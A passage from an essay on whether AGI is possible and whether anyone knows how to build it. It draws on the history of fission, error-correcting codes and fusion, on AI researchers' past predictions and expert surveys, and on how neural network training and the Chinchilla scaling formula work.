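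In that same month Otto Hahn and Friedrich Strassmann, in Berlin, found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produces barium, whose atoms weigh little more than half as much. The uranium nucleus was splitting in two, a process now called fission. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) notes that physicists had been causing fission since 1934 without recognising it. Enrico Fermi's team thought it was making new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that the nucleus might be breaking up, but she offered no proof and had little influence.

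After news of fission spread, the chain reaction was easy to think of. According to Ord, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of it in the previous six years, but Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each did so independently within about a week. They still didn't know whether fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, and Fermi put the chance at about 10 per cent. In March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn borrowed a gram of radium and detected the neutrons in one afternoon.

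A reactor took longer. Neutrons from fission have to be slowed down before they will readily split more uranium, using a material that doesn't absorb too many of them. Ordinary water absorbs too many for a reactor that runs on natural uranium, but Szilard's calculations in July 1939 suggested that graphite was promising. Fermi's group started the first reactor, a stack of graphite and uranium in Chicago, on 2 December 1942. That was nine years after Szilard's walk, and for more than five of those years nobody knew that neutrons could split uranium.

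Russell concludes that "betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy", particularly when the future of humanity is at stake. He is arguing against the claim that AGI is impossible, not predicting that it will arrive. In the same passage he says that success isn't certain, is quite unlikely within a few years, and requires several breakthroughs. Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a magazine article from the same year, criticises a report in which a panel of AI researchers said superhuman robots were probably not "even possible". He objects that the panel gave no evidence, and asks what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the brain.

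The corrected history still supports Russell's point that an eminent scientist's dismissal doesn't settle the matter. It doesn't support the idea that a missing insight tends to turn up overnight. Szilard was also lucky, which the popular version leaves out. In 1933 nobody knew whether any element could sustain a chain reaction, and if none could, he would have been wrong however ingenious he was. People who think AGI is possible have better grounds than he had, because human brains already show that general intelligence can exist.

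### Error-correcting codes

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon proved mathematically that engineers could have the near-perfect reliability they wanted, at a useful speed, over unreliable channels such as noisy telephone lines. Suppose a channel carries binary digits and randomly flips 11 per cent of them. The obvious remedy is to send every digit three times and let the receiver take a majority vote. This cuts the error rate to about 3.4 per cent, but the message takes three times as long. More repetition reduces errors further but makes the message even slower. Engineers had generally assumed that near-perfect reliability would require sending almost nothing.

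Shannon proved them wrong. Every such channel has a capacity, and people can send at any rate below it with as few errors as they like. If the channel flips a fraction *p* of the digits, the capacity in bits per transmitted digit is

*C* = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.11 this is 1 − 0.350 − 0.150, or almost exactly half a bit. So a sender who uses slightly more than two digits per message bit can make errors as rare as anyone wants, if the code works on long enough blocks.

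The proof considers codes chosen at random. For example, a sender might pack 4,500 bits of message into 10,000 transmitted digits.

1. There are 2^4500 possible messages. Toss coins to give each one its own string of 10,000 digits, called its codeword.
2. The channel will flip about 1,100 of the 10,000 digits. The chance that it flips more than 1,250 is about one in a million.
3. The receiver looks for a codeword that differs from what arrived in at most 1,250 places. No more than about 2^5436 of the 2^10000 possible strings are that close. A given wrong codeword is therefore among them with a probability of at most 2^−4564. There are 2^4500 codewords, so the chance that any wrong one is close enough to cause confusion is at most 2^−64, which is negligible.
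4. Averaged over every way the coins could fall, the code therefore fails about once in a million messages. At least one code must do as well as the average, so a code that good exists.

The proof doesn't identify the code. In one respect it is more useful than Nash's proof about Hex, because it implies that most randomly chosen codes are good. An engineer could get a good code by tossing coins, but the receiver would then have to compare each message with more than 10^1354 codewords. Engineers lacked a code that came close to the limit and had enough structure to be decoded quickly.

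Robert Gallager solved most of this problem in his 1960 doctoral thesis at MIT, which he published over the next three years. In his codes, every digit takes part in a few checks, and each check requires a small group of digits to contain an even number of ones. The receiver starts with a guess about each digit and repeatedly uses the checks to revise its guesses until every check is satisfied. If each digit is in three checks and each check covers six digits, the code carries half a bit of information per digit. In very long blocks, it can correct the errors from a channel that flips about 8.4 per cent of the digits, while Shannon's limit is 11 per cent. But computers in the 1960s were too slow to show how well such codes worked at useful lengths, and engineers largely forgot them.

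In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes, which combine two simple codes whose decoders pass estimates back and forth. The codes needed about 17 per cent more signal power than the theoretical minimum, and many specialists at first suspected a mistake. David MacKay and Radford Neal then rediscovered Gallager's codes, and by 2001 researchers had simulated an improved version that came within 1 per cent of the minimum. In 2009 Erdal Arıkan described a family of practical codes and proved that they approach capacity as the blocks get longer.

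Shannon proved in 1948 that good error-correcting codes existed, but nobody knew how to make a usable one, and it took 45 years to come close to the limit he had proved. For about thirty of those years, a method that nearly worked, Robert Gallager's low-density parity-check codes, had already been published, but hardly anyone knew how good it was. Researchers who favour scaling may be in Gallager's position, with a method that is better than most people realise, though many methods are forgotten because they don't work well.

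### Fusion power

Stars shine by fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Arthur Eddington suggested this in 1920, and Hans Bethe worked out the reactions in the late 1930s. American engineers set off a fusion bomb in 1952. So it is certain that fusion is possible and that people can cause it. But a power plant has to do it slowly and under control, and produce more electricity than it uses.

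The Sun is a poor model for a fusion reactor. It holds its fuel together with its own gravity, and each cubic metre of its core produces less than 300 watts, about as much as a compost heap. Engineers have to use a more reactive fuel, a mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen (deuterium and tritium), and heat it to over 100 million degrees, several times hotter than the centre of the Sun. In 1955 John Lawson calculated how dense the fuel must be, and how long it must stay hot, for a reactor to produce more energy than it uses, so engineers have known the target since then. That same year the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference, predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades.

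Seventy-one years later, no fusion plant supplies electricity. The most important result so far came in December 2022, when the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a pellet of fuel and got 3.15 megajoules back. By 2025 its best shot had returned 8.6 megajoules. But the lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid per shot, so the facility as a whole is still far from breaking even. ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, confines its fuel with magnets and should produce ten times the heat that goes into the fuel. Its managers don't plan to run it on deuterium and tritium until 2039, and it will not generate electricity. Private companies are more optimistic. In early 2026 Commonwealth Fusion Systems was assembling a smaller magnetic machine in Massachusetts that it hoped to switch on in 2027.

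Many of the remaining obstacles to fusion power are engineering problems. Nobody has shown that a reactor's walls can survive years of neutron bombardment, or that a plant can make its own tritium, which hardly exists in nature. The plant must also produce power at a price customers will pay. Physicists have a definite target and know the relevant laws much better than anyone knows the laws of intelligence, if there are any, but seven decades of work haven't produced a commercial plant. If a similar effort on AGI fails for just as long, that won't show that AGI is impossible, but even if AGI is possible, it may not be built within a lifetime.

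### Simulated flight and real flight

Colin Hales, an engineer and neuroscientist, thinks AI researchers have learned the wrong lesson from these inventions. In *The modern phlogiston*, published in The Conversation, he observes that people cooked with fire long before they had a theory of combustion, and that the Wrights flew before anyone had worked out the detailed physics. In both cases, they used the real phenomenon instead of computing it. A computer model of fire doesn't burn, and a flight simulator doesn't move a trainee pilot from Melbourne to London.

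Hales says AGI researchers are the only people who expect a computed model of a natural phenomenon to be the phenomenon itself. He compares them to someone who spends sixty years building better flight simulators and wonders why he never reaches London. Hales would prefer to build artificial brain tissue from inorganic materials. It would reproduce the electrical pulses that brain cells send one another and the electromagnetic fields through which he says they interact. He would then study the tissue to find out whether and how it works.

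He is mostly right about the history. The Wrights did many calculations, but they based them on measurements, and mathematicians were still developing the modern theory of why wings lift. His proposal also assumes that AGI is possible and that nobody yet knows how to build it. He disagrees with other researchers about how to reach it.

The analogy assumes that thinking is like flying or burning. A flight moves a body from one place to another, and no calculation does that. But when an activity produces information, simulating it amounts to doing it. A simulated calculator really adds, and a computer that simulates a chess player really plays chess. Even in aviation, an autopilot program that has learned to land in a good simulator can land a real aircraft if someone connects it to the controls. If AGI means performing as well as people do on cognitive tasks, it produces answers, plans and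 instructions, which are equally useful whether they come from tissue or from a program.

Hales could reply that brains produce their answers using physical fields that no program has. If these fields affect what a person says or does, a model that leaves them out might fail. But programmers can add them to the model, unless the fields do something that is uncomputable or would take too much computation to simulate. He gives no evidence that they do. His objection may be stronger against the separate claim that a computer would be conscious.

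### Failures that nobody remembers

Wilbur Wright in 1899 and the readers of Shannon's paper in 1948 believed that something was possible and that nobody knew how to do it, and they were right about both. But a few famous cases don't show how often people with such beliefs go on to succeed.

Historical examples overstate how often technologies judged possible were later built, because people write books about the ones that succeeded. Suppose that scientists judged 100 technologies possible and ten were later built. If historians remember nine of the successes but only five of the 90 failures, about 64 per cent of the remembered cases succeeded, although the true rate is 10 per cent.

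Many technologies that people thought possible have yet to become practical, even some with a working example in nature. In 1912 the chemist Giacomo Ciamician imagined forests of glass tubes that would make fuel from sunlight, as leaves do. Laboratories have since built devices that work on this principle, but none seriously competes with ordinary fuel. Peas and beans get nitrogen from the air with the help of bacteria in their roots. Biologists have hoped since the 1970s to give wheat the same ability, but wheat farmers still rely on fertiliser. Both efforts may yet succeed, and AGI may be easier or harder than either.

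A similar bias affects estimates of how long such technologies take to arrive. Histories of inventions leave out hopes that haven't been fulfilled yet, so they make the usual wait look shorter than it is. A hope from 1900 that takes 300 years to fulfil, for example, won't appear in them until 2200. A fairer test would start from an old list, written before anyone knew the outcomes, and count the unfinished items too.

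Ord chose the atomic bomb as a case because historians have studied it so thoroughly and because five major powers attempted it at once. Even so, he warns that the same process might not turn out the same way twice. He suggests readers treat its history as an "account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land", which can warn them of dangers they hadn't considered but is not a map.

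## What AI researchers have predicted, admitted and told surveys

Researchers have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, often with dates, so there is something like the record of old predictions needed to test such hopes fairly. Most of the predicted dates that have passed were wrong. Many researchers then became less sure that they knew how to build such a machine, but far fewer stopped believing that it was possible.

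### The founders' dates

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955, reprinted in 2006), McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues wanted machines to use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought ten carefully selected people could make a significant advance on "one or more" of these in two months. People sometimes say they expected to create artificial intelligence in one summer, but they promised less than that. McCarthy later recalled, as quoted by History of Data Science, that he had expected "real progress" if everyone interested could work together without distractions. Instead, people came and went, and he complained that they mostly stuck to the ideas they had brought with them.

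Two of the visitors, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, brought a working program that proved theorems in logic. In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. They also predicted that critics would find real aesthetic value in a computer's music, and that most psychological theories would take the form of programs. Simon had first announced these predictions in a 1957 talk. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the world chess champion, forty years after that talk. In 1996, a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s.

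In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a person can do. He meant technical capability, and he thought costs would determine which jobs people kept. Marvin Minsky wrote in *Computation* (1967) that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

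Simon was confident partly because he thought he had the method in outline. He, Newell and Cliff Shaw had written a program called the General Problem Solver, which compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference between them, and looked up an action that reduces differences of that kind. If something prevented the action, removing the obstacle became the next goal. The procedure was not specific to one subject, and it worked on logic problems and on puzzles about ferrying people across a river. But a programmer first had to supply the relevant differences and actions, which is often the hard part of a real problem. Larger problems also had too many possible sequences of actions for the program to search.

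### Dreyfus and the successful first step

Machine translation had already disappointed people in the same way. In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Its developers suggested that machine translation might be solved within three to five years. In 1966 a committee advising the US government concluded that machines were slower and less accurate than human translators and cost twice as much, and most of the funding stopped.

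The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, argued in 1960 that improving the existing methods would not be enough. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", in a story about a child looking for his toy box. A translator has to realise that the pen is a playpen, since a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Rules of grammar don't supply that fact or the countless others like it that a translator needs.

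Hubert Dreyfus generalised the criticism in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation. In translation, game playing, problem solving and pattern recognition, he found early success on simple tasks followed by unexpected difficulty. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program, for example, had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Researchers nevertheless described each result as progress towards human-level intelligence. By that standard, Dreyfus wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he credited Bar-Hillel with naming the mistake of assuming that a successful first step begins a path that leads to the goal.

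This was a good objection to the claim that researchers already had a method. It doesn't show that a given method will fail, because some first steps do lead to the goal. The Wrights' 59-second flight was a first step towards crossing the Atlantic, and they flew farther by improving the same kind of machine. To tell whether a first step leads to the goal, one has to know what else the goal requires, and in 1965 neither Dreyfus nor his opponents knew that about intelligence.

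Critics of a method can also be wrong about what will replace it. Bar-Hillel saw that a program could handle his sentence if it had something like a universal encyclopaedia, but he dismissed the idea as "utterly chimerical". Developers have since trained language models on a large part of the world's writing, and these models handle the sentence easily. He was right that the approach of 1954 would not reach its goal, but this did not make the goal unreachable. Dreyfus was more careful than his reputation suggests. He thought further progress might require a different sort of computer, and that the only existing prototype was the human brain, so he did not deny that some kind of machine could be intelligent.

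### McCarthy's Einsteins

McCarthy, who had expected real progress from a summer, became one of the clearest spokesmen for the view that AGI is possible and nobody knows how to build it. In a much-quoted remark from the late 1970s, he said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, and that what one wanted was "1.7 Einsteins" and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins first. He expected it to take between 5 and 500 years. (The remark circulates in several versions, and one adds two Maxwells and five Faradays.)

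The Manhattan Project was a huge engineering effort by people who already knew that uranium could sustain a chain reaction. McCarthy was saying that AI had not reached that point, so spending more on engineering would be premature. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers he revised until 2007, he wrote that a few people hoped to reach human-level intelligence by writing more programs of the existing kind and assembling vast collections of facts. Most researchers, he said, believed that "new fundamental ideas are required", so nobody could predict when it would happen. He still expected it to happen, and said he was inclined to bet on the twenty-first century.

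Minsky moved in the same direction. In 2003 he complained that AI had been "brain-dead" since the 1970s because researchers had neglected common sense in favour of narrow applications. But neither man concluded that machines can't think.

AI researchers could keep believing without contradiction that AGI was possible in principle, because that belief had never depended on their programs. It rested on the claims that computers are universal and that brains are physical, and the failure of the General Problem Solver had no bearing on either. Other evidence could undermine the belief, such as the discovery of an uncomputable process in the brain, though a sceptic may find it suspicious that decades of failure did not. The failures are relevant to whether people can find a method, and especially to how soon. McCarthy's range of 5 to 500 years was wide enough to take account of them, but a forecast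 that wide is also very hard to prove wrong.

### Ninety-five predictions

Famous quotations are a poor sample of AI predictions, since people tend to repeat the most embarrassing ones. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had collected. They could extract a date for human-level AI from 95 of them.

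More than a third of these forecasters predicted that human-level AI would arrive 16 to 25 years after the time of writing, regardless of the year in which they wrote. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that experts' predictions differed from those of non-experts, or that recent predictions differed from older ones that had already failed. They also tested whether forecasters choose a date just before they expect to die, so that AI would arrive in time to save them, and found no evidence of this.

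They explained the poor record by what psychologists know about expertise. People become good judges when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone who predicts AGI faces a single event that hasn't happened yet, and may never get feedback. Designing learning algorithms also takes a different skill from estimating how many more the field will need.

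AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, later corrected errors in the collection and found that the few predictions from before 1980 were probably more optimistic than later ones. It also found that people who work specifically on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, and that people who announced a date in public gave earlier ones than similar people who answered surveys. Someone who thinks AGI is 200 years away, or that nobody can say, has little reason to say so publicly. The 95 dates therefore reflect the views of people who volunteer predictions more than those of the whole field.

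Forecasters may also keep choosing about twenty years because it is soon enough to justify starting work now, but far enough away that nobody will ask them for results before they retire. Whatever the reason, the study gives good grounds for ignoring any one person's date, but not for thinking that AGI is impossible, since people can be right that something will happen even if they are badly wrong about when.

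### What promises do

Sociologists have studied why people make such promises and what happens afterwards. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Borup and colleagues, 2006) reviews research built on the idea that expectations help to bring about the activity they describe. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip describe a cycle in which researchers promise that a technology will be useful, and a funder accepts the promise and pays for work on it. Other researchers then join for the money and the interesting colleagues. Once enough people have committed themselves, the promise becomes a requirement that the researchers have to meet, or at least show progress towards.

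The Dartmouth proposal fits this account because it was a grant application. McCarthy and his colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 and received $7,500. Machine translation also fits, since the government stopped funding it when researchers missed a target they had set themselves.

*AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks in the AAAI panel's 2025 report, describes several cycles in which excessive hopes led to "AI winters", when funding dried up. It also describes how social scientists, acting on the promise of self-driving lorries, studied how to help drivers who would lose their jobs, but the lorries did not arrive in the predicted time. In the panel's survey, 74 per cent of those who answered the questions on this theme said that hype was driving the direction of AI research, and 79 per cent said that the current perception of AI's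 capabilities didn't match reality.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found something similar in his study of missile guidance. The builders knew how uncertain the measurements were, while managers and users one step away from the work were more confident. He called this the certainty trough, because uncertainty is lowest at a middle distance from the work. His finding suggests that what builders admit is worth considering alongside what their organisations announce.

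None of this refutes the belief that AGI is possible. Promoters of aeroplanes and nuclear reactors also needed money, and their machines worked. Explaining why people hold a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. If the explanation shows that they would hold it whatever the facts were, their opinion no longer counts as evidence, but the belief may still be true.

Suppose that nine in ten grant applicants would call their goal reachable if it were, and eight in ten would do so if it weren't. A funder who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the goal was reachable should raise that to 9/(9 + 8), or about 53 per cent, after hearing an applicant call it reachable. The statement is very weak evidence for the goal, but it doesn't count against it. A funder who wanted a better reason would have to examine the applicant's arguments.

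Incentives don't always favour optimism. After the AI winters, according to AAAI, AI researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future, and many who worked on machine learning avoided even the phrase "artificial intelligence". Researchers can also benefit from admitting ignorance. McCarthy's claim that AI needed fundamental ideas was also an argument for funding the kind of basic research he did. Today, academics without access to huge computers have some reason to hope that more computing power won't be enough to build AGI.

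### When researchers expect it

Surveys avoid one of these problems by asking people who would not otherwise have announced a date. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts have run the best-known series since 2016. Their *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had 2,778 participants, who had all recently published at one of six leading AI venues.

The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which the survey defined as unaided machines that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi's commentary on the results, calls this a very high bar because it includes physical tasks as well as intellectual ones. It is stricter than the usual definition of AGI. Respondents had to judge whether such machines were feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt them, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.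 That assumption excludes many of the defeaters that Chalmers set aside in his argument, such as a nuclear war.

Some respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of success, and others gave the chance of success within a set number of years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. In the 2023 survey, it was 2047. Researchers can disagree widely and still produce such an average, since one who says 90 per cent and another who says 10 per cent also average 50.

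The survey's average shows when researchers expect such machines, but not whether they think AGI is possible, because the method assumes that the machines will come eventually. The curves are gamma distributions, which always rise to 100 per cent in the end. If a researcher sees a 30 per cent chance that such machines will never exist, the curve can only approximate that view with a very late date.

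Grace and colleagues asked other participants, chosen at random, about the "full automation of labour", the point when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the two predicted dates should be about the same. They were 69 years apart in 2023 and have been far apart in every round.

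| Survey conducted in | Researchers | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Part of the explanation may be that people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. It is easier to imagine an obstacle to replacing a surgeon than an obstacle to automating "every task". Whatever the cause, a change of wording moves the answer by more than half a century, much more than the answers have moved since 2016, so neither 2047 nor 2042 is a precise measurement.

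AI Impacts conducted the latest round of its survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, a long delay in this field. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, then removed people it had invited by mistake. The team warns that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at the venues it used to compile its invitation list.

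The direction of the forecasts is more informative than the dates. In 2016 respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task within 45 years, and by the end of 2024 that had fallen to 18 years, so researchers do not always place AGI the same distance away. The largest change came between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, and respondents seem to have been reacting to what they saw machines do. Even so, 18 years falls within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found most popular with forecasters who turned out to be wrong.

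A survey of this kind can't show which respondents forecast well. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to find out, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of an article by that agency. The institute asks experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public for specific predictions about AI and measures their accuracy over time. This supplies some of the feedback that Armstrong and Sotala found missing, although a person who predicts next year's systems well may still be wrong about AGI.

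Researchers who give a date for AGI on the assumption that it will eventually arrive can also sound more confident than they are. Suppose someone sees an 80 per cent chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance that it arrives by 2050. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. These two answers still don't show how likely the person thinks it is that AGI is impossible, because the remaining 20 per cent includes both a later arrival and no arrival at all.

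### Whether current methods are enough

In the AAAI panel's survey, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. People cite this figure more often than any other as evidence of doubt about the method. Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67 per cent worked mainly at universities and 19 per cent in corporate research. About a fifth were students.

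Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported this as 76 per cent of the 475 respondents, and TechFinitive's *Today’s large language models may never be good enough* as three quarters of them. But not all 475 answered every question, because respondents chose which themes to answer. Just over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, 36 per cent those on perception and reality, and 31 per cent those on embodied AI. Working back from the published percentages, such as 68.86 and 54.49 for AI agents, gives 167 respondents on that theme and 160 on ethics and safety.

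If the share who answered the question about scaling was also between 31 and 55 per cent, roughly 150 to 260 people answered it, and between 110 and 200 of them doubted that scaling would work. With 150 randomly chosen people, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way, which would still leave a clear majority. The bigger problem is that the respondents were not randomly chosen. People with strong opinions about AGI may have been more likely to answer questions about it, and nobody knows which way that would push the result.

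Live Science also narrowed the question to large language models, whereas the survey asked about current AI approaches in general. This makes the respondents sound less sceptical than they were, since someone could doubt that language models will reach AGI but expect another existing technique to get there. TechFinitive quotes a reason for doubt from Stuart Russell, who was on the panel. He said that the benefits of scaling "in the conventional sense" had visibly levelled off about a year earlier. Developers have since changed their methods as well as their budgets, so a researcher who gave the same answer today might be doubting a different set of methods.

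Doubting that scaling will work is not the same as saying that no method is known, since a respondent might expect some other known technique to succeed. Of the AAAI respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8 per cent thought that symbolic techniques, which apply explicit rules to explicit statements, would have to make up at least half of any system with human-level reasoning. Hardly any of them would claim to have a procedure that is certain to work, but they do have an approach in mind. Conversely, someone might think scaling quite likely to succeed and still say that nobody *knows* how to build AGI, because nobody can show beforehand that scaling will work.

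Predictions that AGI will arrive and doubts about how to build it also come mostly from different groups of people. The AI Impacts surveys collected predicted dates, while AAAI's 76 per cent figure refers to respondents who doubted that scaling current methods would produce AGI. If half of one group expects AGI by 2042 and three quarters of another doubts current methods, it doesn't follow that any particular person believes both. On a related question, seven in ten AAAI respondents opposed halting research aimed at AGI until it can be made safe, but a person who thought AGI impossible might also oppose a halt because they saw no need for one.

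A survey reported by Tech Brew (2025) came closer to asking about possibility. Of the AI researchers surveyed, 51 per cent agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, 24 per cent disagreed, and the rest were neutral. The 24 per cent may include people who think AGI is possible but not inevitable. The survey didn't ask when AGI would arrive.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. It asked them both whether AGI can be built and whether current methods are enough to build it. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, gives the results. In the poll, AGI meant a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Only 3.9 per cent said that nobody can build it, but 52.4 per cent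 said that it needs a fundamental breakthrough. Current methods were sufficient according to 19.4 per cent, and 26.2 per cent thought they might be.

These percentages correspond to 4 people who thought AGI impossible and 54 who thought it needed a breakthrough. Even if all 4 were among the 54, at least 50 of the 103 respondents, about half, thought AGI needed a breakthrough but did not call it impossible. This is the most direct evidence available that working researchers hold something like both beliefs, that AGI is possible and that they don't yet know how to build it. However, the poll was small and run by a news organisation, and its respondents may not be typical of the field.

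The poll also suggests that people can believe AGI needs a breakthrough without expecting a long wait. Of the 103 respondents, 23 said that AGI already exists and 45 said that it will arrive within five years. At least 19 of these 68 people must also be among the 54 who said that AGI needs a breakthrough. Some may have contradicted themselves by saying that AGI exists and still needs one. Any others must expect the breakthrough within five years, which is much more optimistic than McCarthy's 5 to 500 years.

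## Trained systems and the meaning of not knowing how

People who say that AGI already exists, or will within five years, usually mean systems that companies train. Newell and Simon wrote the rule by which the General Problem Solver chose its next action, so they could point to it. The developers of a language model wrote only the procedure that produced the model. They can repeat the procedure to get another model, but they mostly can't say how either one does what it does.

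### Training as a search

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that make the network give good answers. The smallest possible network has one parameter, *w*, and multiplies its input by *w*. Suppose a developer wants the output to be 6 when the input is 2, and measures the error as the square of the difference between the network's output and 6.

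1. The parameter starts at 1, so the answer is 2 and the error is 16.
2. The training program calculates how steeply the error changes as *w* changes. At this point the slope is 16, and the error falls as *w* rises. The program raises *w* by a tenth of the slope, to 2.6. The answer becomes 5.2 and the error drops to 0.64.
3. The slope is now 3.2, so the program raises *w* by 0.32, to 2.92. The error is then less than 0.03.

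A few more rounds bring *w* very close to 3. The developer never told the program to multiply by three, though in this case anyone can see what the search found by looking at the number.

A language model has billions of parameters, and its training text supplies the right answers. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The error is small if the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. The training program calculates the slope for every parameter at once, meaning how the error changes as that parameter changes, and adjusts them all slightly to reduce the error. This takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate the slopes. Natural selection also searches without understanding, but it tries changes at random, whereas training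 uses the slopes to choose the direction of each change. So "just search" can be a practical method here, although it was no help to someone trying to explain dark matter by testing every hypothesis.

Developers usually add a later stage in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training by reward, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that in the long run, general methods of this sort outperform methods that rely on human knowledge. He observed that researchers keep building what they know into their programs, which helps at first but later holds them back, until a rival approach wins by using far more computing power. Researchers who had tried to give chess programs a human understanding of the game were dismayed when Deep Blue won by massive search. Twenty years later,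 search at scale also prevailed in Go, in programs that also learned by playing themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex" and that developers should build in only methods for finding them. If he is right, the Dartmouth group did not need to describe intelligence feature by feature, and Deutsch was wrong to think that programmers must understand creativity before they can produce it. But Sutton chose his own examples, and in each of them success is easy to tell from failure, as when a program wins or loses a game. General intelligence has no agreed score that could guide a program's search in the same way.

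People often cite the essay in favour of ever larger language models, though it never mentions them. Sutton ends by asking for agents that can discover as we can, rather than ones that contain what we have discovered, and a model trained on human writing looks rather like the second kind. R&D World (2026) reports that he has since praised the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus for his long campaign about the limitations of these models. This praise fits the essay quite well, though the magazine presents it as a reversal.

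### What the scaling formula predicts

Sutton didn't say how much computing power a given improvement takes. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured this for one quantity, the error in predicting the next token. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

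*L* is the average error, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is an estimate of the error that even a perfect predictor would make, since most sentences can continue in several ways. The next term is the error from the model's limited size, and the last is the error from limited data.

Chinchilla, the model built to test the paper's conclusions, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. For these values the formula gives an error of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. This is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens, since *e*^1.94 is about 7. Making both the model and the text ten times larger would take a hundred times as much computing and, by the formula, reduce the error to about 1.81, or six equally likely tokens.

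The formula showed that developers had been building models too large for the text they trained them on. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but only 300 billion tokens of text, and the formula gives it a higher error, 1.99, for a similar amount of computing. Many developers then adopted a rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this rule minimises the error only for a fixed training budget. Developers now often train small models on far more text than the rule suggests, because small models are cheaper to run.

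Later work has found problems with the formula. *Chinchilla Scaling*, an attempt by the research organisation Epoch AI to replicate the fit, warned that many results relying on the original constants may need revising. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula predicts the error of much larger models poorly, and does worse as the gap in computing grows. Hoffmann's team had noticed a bend in their own data that suggested the same problem. This matters because forecasting future models from present ones requires that kind of extrapolation.

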